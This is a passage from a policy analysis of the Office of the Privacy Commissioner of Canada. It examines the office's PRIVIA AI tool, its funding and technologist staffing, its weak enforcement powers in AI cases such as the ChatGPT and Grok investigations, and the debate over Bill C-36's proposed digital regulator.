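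Keeping personal information out is probably the strongest of these safeguards, because a leaked or inaccurate summary of a public document does little harm. That safeguard will be harder to maintain as the tool grows. In its 2026-27 plan, the OPC (2026) committed to expanding PRIVIA's functions and following the federal government's FASTER principles, which call for AI use to be fair, accountable, secure, transparent, educated and relevant.

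The OPC does not appear to have published an evaluation of PRIVIA. When an MP asked Dufresne at a May 2026 committee hearing what benefits the office expected, he said the tool was "quite contained" and "very safe" and that the OPC was taking small steps, but he gave no figures (House of Commons, 2026). A basic evaluation would count the errors in a sample of summaries and measure whether reading and correcting them takes less time than writing them from scratch.

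### Does building an AI tool help the OPC regulate AI?

Dufresne argues that the work deepens the office's understanding of the technology. The argument has some merit. People who run a language model have to decide who can use it, how long to keep users' prompts and how to handle false output. They also have to write the kind of privacy assessment that the OPC reviews for other institutions. This experience makes them better able to notice when a company leaves something out of its account of its own system.

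PRIVIA may also help employees who had little chance to use AI at work. During the three-year ChatGPT investigation, Dufresne told staff to use ChatGPT only for the investigation.

But the hardest questions in that case were about training data, accuracy and deletion. If PRIVIA runs on another developer's model, the OPC may know little more about the model's training data than any other user. The OPC also kept personal information out of the pilot, so it avoided many of the problems it most needs to understand.

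The timing also limits what PRIVIA could have contributed so far. The ChatGPT lab tests ended in May 2024, five months before the OPC launched its AI strategy. Experience with PRIVIA could have helped staff assess OpenAI's later safeguards or the Grok case, but the OPC has not reported that it did.

The office could learn more by experimenting with models on its servers. For example, analysts could train a small model on invented personal records, try to delete one person's details from it, and then ask indirect questions to see whether it still reveals them. This would test the kind of blocking that OpenAI described to the regulators without putting anyone's real information at risk.

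## Does the office have enough money, expertise and power to oversee AI?

The OPC most clearly lacks legal power. It can't order a company to change an AI system or fine one that refuses. Its budget has grown, but part of the increase depends on temporary funding, and little of the increase seems to have gone to hiring more technologists. Their skill is harder to judge because the OPC publishes little about what they can do.

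### Money and staff

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2025) reported to Parliament that it spent $36.9 million and had 229 full-time equivalent staff in 2024-25. It had added 26 of them in a year, using temporary funding from the 2023 federal budget. Some of that money was for reducing a backlog of complaints and dealing with data breaches. The rest was for preparing to enforce Bill C-27, an earlier attempt to replace PIPEDA, but Parliament never passed the bill.

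| Fiscal year | Spending | FTEs | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022-23 | $30.8 million | 207 | actual |
| 2023-24 | $34.6 million | 203 | actual |
| 2024-25 | $36.9 million | 229 | actual |
| 2025-26 | $38.4 million | 237 | planned |
| 2026-27 | $32.4 million | 207 | planned, before the funding extension |

The last row shows what the OPC expected once the temporary funding ended: $6 million less than the year before, and 30 fewer FTEs.

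In spring 2026 the government extended the backlog funding for five years but did not make it permanent. Dufresne welcomed the extension at a committee hearing that May, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #41 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*. But he argued that without permanent funding the office would still face "long-term resource constraints" and find it hard to keep pace with technology. He did not say in his opening statement how much the extension was worth.

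Some evidence suggests that the temporary funding helped. Over two years the backlog fell from 24% to 9%. The OPC answered 62% of complaints within its service standards in 2024-25, up from 50% the year before, though its target was 75%. The funding also paid for investigations into complex new technologies, according to the OPC's plan for 2026-27, so losing it could have affected AI cases directly. The office had also gained a new duty, reviewing codes of practice under the money-laundering law, with no money to carry it out.

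Dufresne told the committee that complaints had risen by 82% in 2025-26, to more than 6,000. This figure covers both federal privacy laws, while complaints under PIPEDA alone rose by 109%. The 82% rise is a poor measure of the demand for AI expertise. Part of it came from a change that lets foreign nationals ask federal departments for their personal information, and investigating a late reply to such a request doesn't require a technologist.

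The number of complaints probably overstates the investigators' workload too. An 82% rise to 6,000 implies about 3,300 complaints in 2024-25, but the OPC closed only 1,755 that year while its backlog shrank. Many complaints probably never become formal cases.

The OPC grew from 207 FTEs in 2022-23 to 229 two years later, but its technology unit had 9.5 in June 2022 and nine in October 2025. The OPC's average cost in 2024-25 was about $161,000 per FTE. At that rate, hiring nine more technologists would double the unit for about $1.4 million a year, or 4% of the OPC's spending. AI specialists may cost more than the average employee and would need computing power to test large models. Even so, the sum is small enough that the unit's size seems to reflect the office's priorities as well as a tight budget.

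### Technical skill

In 2022 the OPC acknowledged that keeping up with technology was a challenge and said it was recruiting in AI. In May 2026 Dufresne was still promising to expand the office's expertise in emerging technologies. These statements don't prove much, since almost any regulator could make them.

The ChatGPT investigation gives better evidence. Its lab tests exposed problems with ChatGPT's warnings, settings and data exports. The tests required care, but not much knowledge of how language models work internally.

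The regulators also left out some tests that didn't require OpenAI's cooperation. For example, analysts could have estimated an error rate by asking ChatGPT about several hundred people whose details they had already verified and counting the wrong answers. The regulators published individual errors instead. They may have lacked the time or skill for a larger test, or may have decided that a few examples were enough for the legal finding.

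It is also unclear what the analysts would have done if OpenAI had given them access to its systems. Searching trillions of words of training data for personal information, or testing whether a model still reveals a deleted fact, is different work from examining an app. The OPC has not published a test of this kind, so outsiders have no good way to tell whether its staff could do one.

Smaller questions are also adding to the demand for technical judgement. At the May hearing Michael Barrett, a Conservative MP, asked whether Interac, a Canadian payment network, could confirm users' ages without passing on other details. Dufresne liked the principle but said he would need to assess the tool technically. Each such proposal could mean more work for the same nine people.

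### Legal power

The law firm McCarthy Tétrault, in *Canada's New Privacy Regulator* (2026), described the OPC's role under PIPEDA as "ombuds-like rather than prosecutorial". Geist (2026), a law professor at the University of Ottawa, wrote that privacy critics have long considered this weak enforcement Canada's biggest shortcoming.

The office's lack of enforcement power was clear when Clearview AI refused to follow the regulators' recommendations. More technologists would not have helped, because the company did not deny collecting images of people's faces.

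Organisations that had broken the law accepted and carried out 87% of the OPC's recommendations in 2024-25, just short of its 90% target. But every recommendation counts equally in that figure, whether a small firm rewrites a privacy notice or a company refuses to delete its database of faces. When a large company resists, the OPC has to rely on the courts, and Dufresne listed that reliance in May as one of the limits on his office's capacity. The OPC published its findings on Facebook in 2019 but did not win in the Federal Court of Appeal until 2024. It has also asked the Federal Court for an order against Aylo, which runs some of the world's largest pornographic sites.

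Binding orders wouldn't guarantee prompt compliance, though. A company would have to either comply with an order or challenge it, but a determined company could still spend years in court. The provincial orders against Clearview were still in litigation more than four years later.

Stronger powers would also increase the need for technical proof. Facebook tried to strike out much of the OPC's evidence in a case where the OPC had no power to fine it. A company facing a penalty of hundreds of millions of dollars would have more reason to question how an analyst ran a test and whether the result still applied to its current model. Regulators would need records detailed enough for another expert to repeat the test.

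Access to evidence is a separate problem. The OPC can already compel a company to produce records, yet OpenAI refused to let the regulators examine its systems. A Canadian power to enter premises probably helps little when the servers and engineers are abroad. Without access to the systems, even an excellent team would have had to trust much of OpenAI's account.

### Why did the ChatGPT case take three years?

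It is tempting to blame a shortage of technologists, but the dates don't support that.

The lab tests ended in May 2024, two years before publication. During the case, four regulators had to apply four laws, question OpenAI, send it preliminary findings, consider its objections and assess its new safeguards. They have not said how long each step took. More analysts might have broadened the tests or repeated them on newer models, but there is no evidence that the lab work delayed the rest of the case.

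The OPC finished the Grok investigation less than five months after expanding it, with an office of about the same size. That case was easier in some ways because the harm was visible in the images, the OPC did not have to reconstruct years of data collection, and it was already investigating X Corp. So the length of an AI case seems to depend heavily on what the regulator has to prove and how many parties are involved.

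The three years matter whatever their cause, because findings about models that OpenAI had already retired can establish how the law applies to AI but offer little assurance about the product people use now.

### Fewer full investigations

Dufresne's main response to the pressure on his office is the transformation plan he announced in January 2025. It reorganised the OPC, cut executive posts by 10% and called for quicker alternatives to full investigations. The plan itself did not add money or legal powers.

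In 2024-25 the office closed most complaints through early resolution or summary investigations, which end in a brief report or letter. It closed 388 PIPEDA complaints and 1,194 Privacy Act complaints this way, leaving about 170 closed complaints that needed more work. The technologists supported 37 investigations that year. If most of those were among the 170, the technologists may have been involved in about a fifth of the harder cases.

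The OPC's review of how LinkedIn used personal data to train AI is an example of an alternative to formal enforcement. LinkedIn paused the training after the OPC raised the matter, without a full investigation or a court order. A quick pause may do more for the people whose data was involved than a critical report three years later.

But a voluntary pause depends on the company's goodwill, and the company can end it. It also produces less public evidence than a full report of findings, so other developers learn less about what the law requires. The approach works best with companies that, unlike Clearview, want to avoid a dispute.

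### What would Bill C-36 change?

To address weak enforcement, the government has proposed moving private-sector enforcement from the Privacy Commissioner to a Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission, which would have stronger powers and five members appointed by the cabinet. Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI, introduced the proposal as Bill C-36 on June 15, 2026. The same commission would enforce Bill C-34, an online safety bill that would restrict social media for children under 16 and regulate AI chatbots.

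According to Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-36* (2026), one of the five members would become the Privacy and Consumer Data Commissioner, who would investigate complaints, conduct audits and issue notices containing orders or penalties. The wider commission would review those notices, do research and write guidance. Companies could appeal some decisions, including orders and penalties, to the Federal Court.

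Penalties could reach $10 million or 3% of a company's global revenue, according to Global News' *How the federal government’s proposed digital regulator would work*. McCarthy Tétrault adds that the higher amount would apply, so a company with $10 billion in revenue could face a penalty of up to $300 million. For the most serious offences, such as obstructing the regulator's work, the maximum would rise to $25 million or 5%. That might discourage a company from refusing access to its systems, though a court would probably have to decide whether refusing counted as obstruction.

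The Justice Department's account does not mention the OPC's technologists or their lab. The new commission would need people who can test AI systems. The OPC would need them too, because it would still oversee federal departments, which also use AI. If the government divided the present unit between the two bodies, each would start with four or five people. If it moved the whole unit to the commission, the OPC would have to build another.

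The transfer would take years even if Parliament passed the bill quickly. Geist (2026), in *New Rights, New Powers, Long Delays*, traced the steps that would have to follow:

1. Parliament passes C-34, because C-36 cannot take effect without it, and the cabinet formally establishes the commission.
2. The cabinet appoints members, and the commission hires staff and writes its rules. Officials expect this to take 12 to 18 months.
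3. The cabinet adds privacy to the commission's mandate.
4. The cabinet brings the new privacy law into force and repeals PIPEDA's private-sector rules. Only then does the OPC lose its role.
5. The cabinet designates the new privacy commissioner, and the commission sets up its privacy division.

Geist, who opposes the transfer, expects no substantive change for Canadians until 2030 or later. A determined cabinet could move faster, but the steps depend on one another. Until the fourth step is complete, the OPC would keep investigating companies' AI with its current powers. It might also struggle to recruit AI specialists to a unit whose future is uncertain.

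Neither bill had taken effect by early December 2026. C-36 had completed only its first reading, according to the Parliament of Canada's *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026), and Rijo reported that it was still pending when Parliament returned in September. C-34 was still under discussion on December 1, when Dufresne told MPs that it could coexist with a separate Senate bill on pornography (Collins, 2026, *Privacy commissioner offers support for C-34 coexisting with Senate pornography bill*). The minister responsible for C-34 was considering amendments.

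### The dispute over the new regulator

Supporters argue that privacy and online safety now overlap too much for separate regulators. In National Magazine's *Is the feds' digital privacy bill enlightened or uncertain?*, Chantal Bernier, a former interim privacy commissioner, gives the example of a deepfake made from someone's personal information. Taylor Owen, who directs a technology policy centre at McGill University, told Global News that a powerful regulator "might be what we need".

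There is also a technical argument for the merger. Testing how well an age-verification system works takes similar skills to checking what data it keeps. One lab could do both jobs, and a larger organisation might be able to afford specialists that the OPC can't.

Critics worry about losing existing expertise. Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told National Magazine that the bill does not require the commission's members to have any particular privacy experience. In the Global News interview, she warned of "a period of chaos" during the transition. McCarthy Tétrault sees advantages in the merger but wrote that it would need real privacy expertise and adequate resources to succeed.

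The other main objection is that the new commissioner would be less independent. The privacy commissioner reports directly to Parliament, whereas the cabinet would choose the new commissioner and a minister could direct some of that commissioner's actions. In *Canada's Digital Super-Regulator*, Geist (2026) called this "a serious downgrade" and noted that the European Union, the United Kingdom and Australia keep privacy and online safety regulators separate. He also asked whether the change could affect the EU's recognition of Canada's privacy protections, which requires an independent authority. OpenMedia, whose *Fix Bill C-36* campaign seeks to keep enforcement with the OPC, objects that the commission would report to the minister who is trying to attract AI investment.

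Bernier is less concerned, because Canada's telecommunications and competition regulators work well without reporting to Parliament. McCarthy Tétrault argues that independence matters most when a regulator investigates the government itself, a job that would stay with the OPC. The distinction is fair, but a government that wants AI companies to invest in Canada also has an interest in how its regulator treats them.

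David Fraser, a privacy lawyer, proposed a compromise in National Magazine. The existing commissioner would gain the power to recommend orders and penalties, and the new commission would hear appeals. This would add the powers that AI oversight lacks without breaking up the team that investigated ChatGPT and Grok, but it would not create the single regulator that the bill's supporters want.

In the OPC's *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada on Bill C-36* (2026), Dufresne welcomed the bill's stronger enforcement powers, took no position on giving them to another body and promised to give Parliament his recommendations later. C-36 would not let the OPC issue binding orders about the government's own AI systems. That power would depend on reform of the Privacy Act, which the government was reviewing in May 2026.
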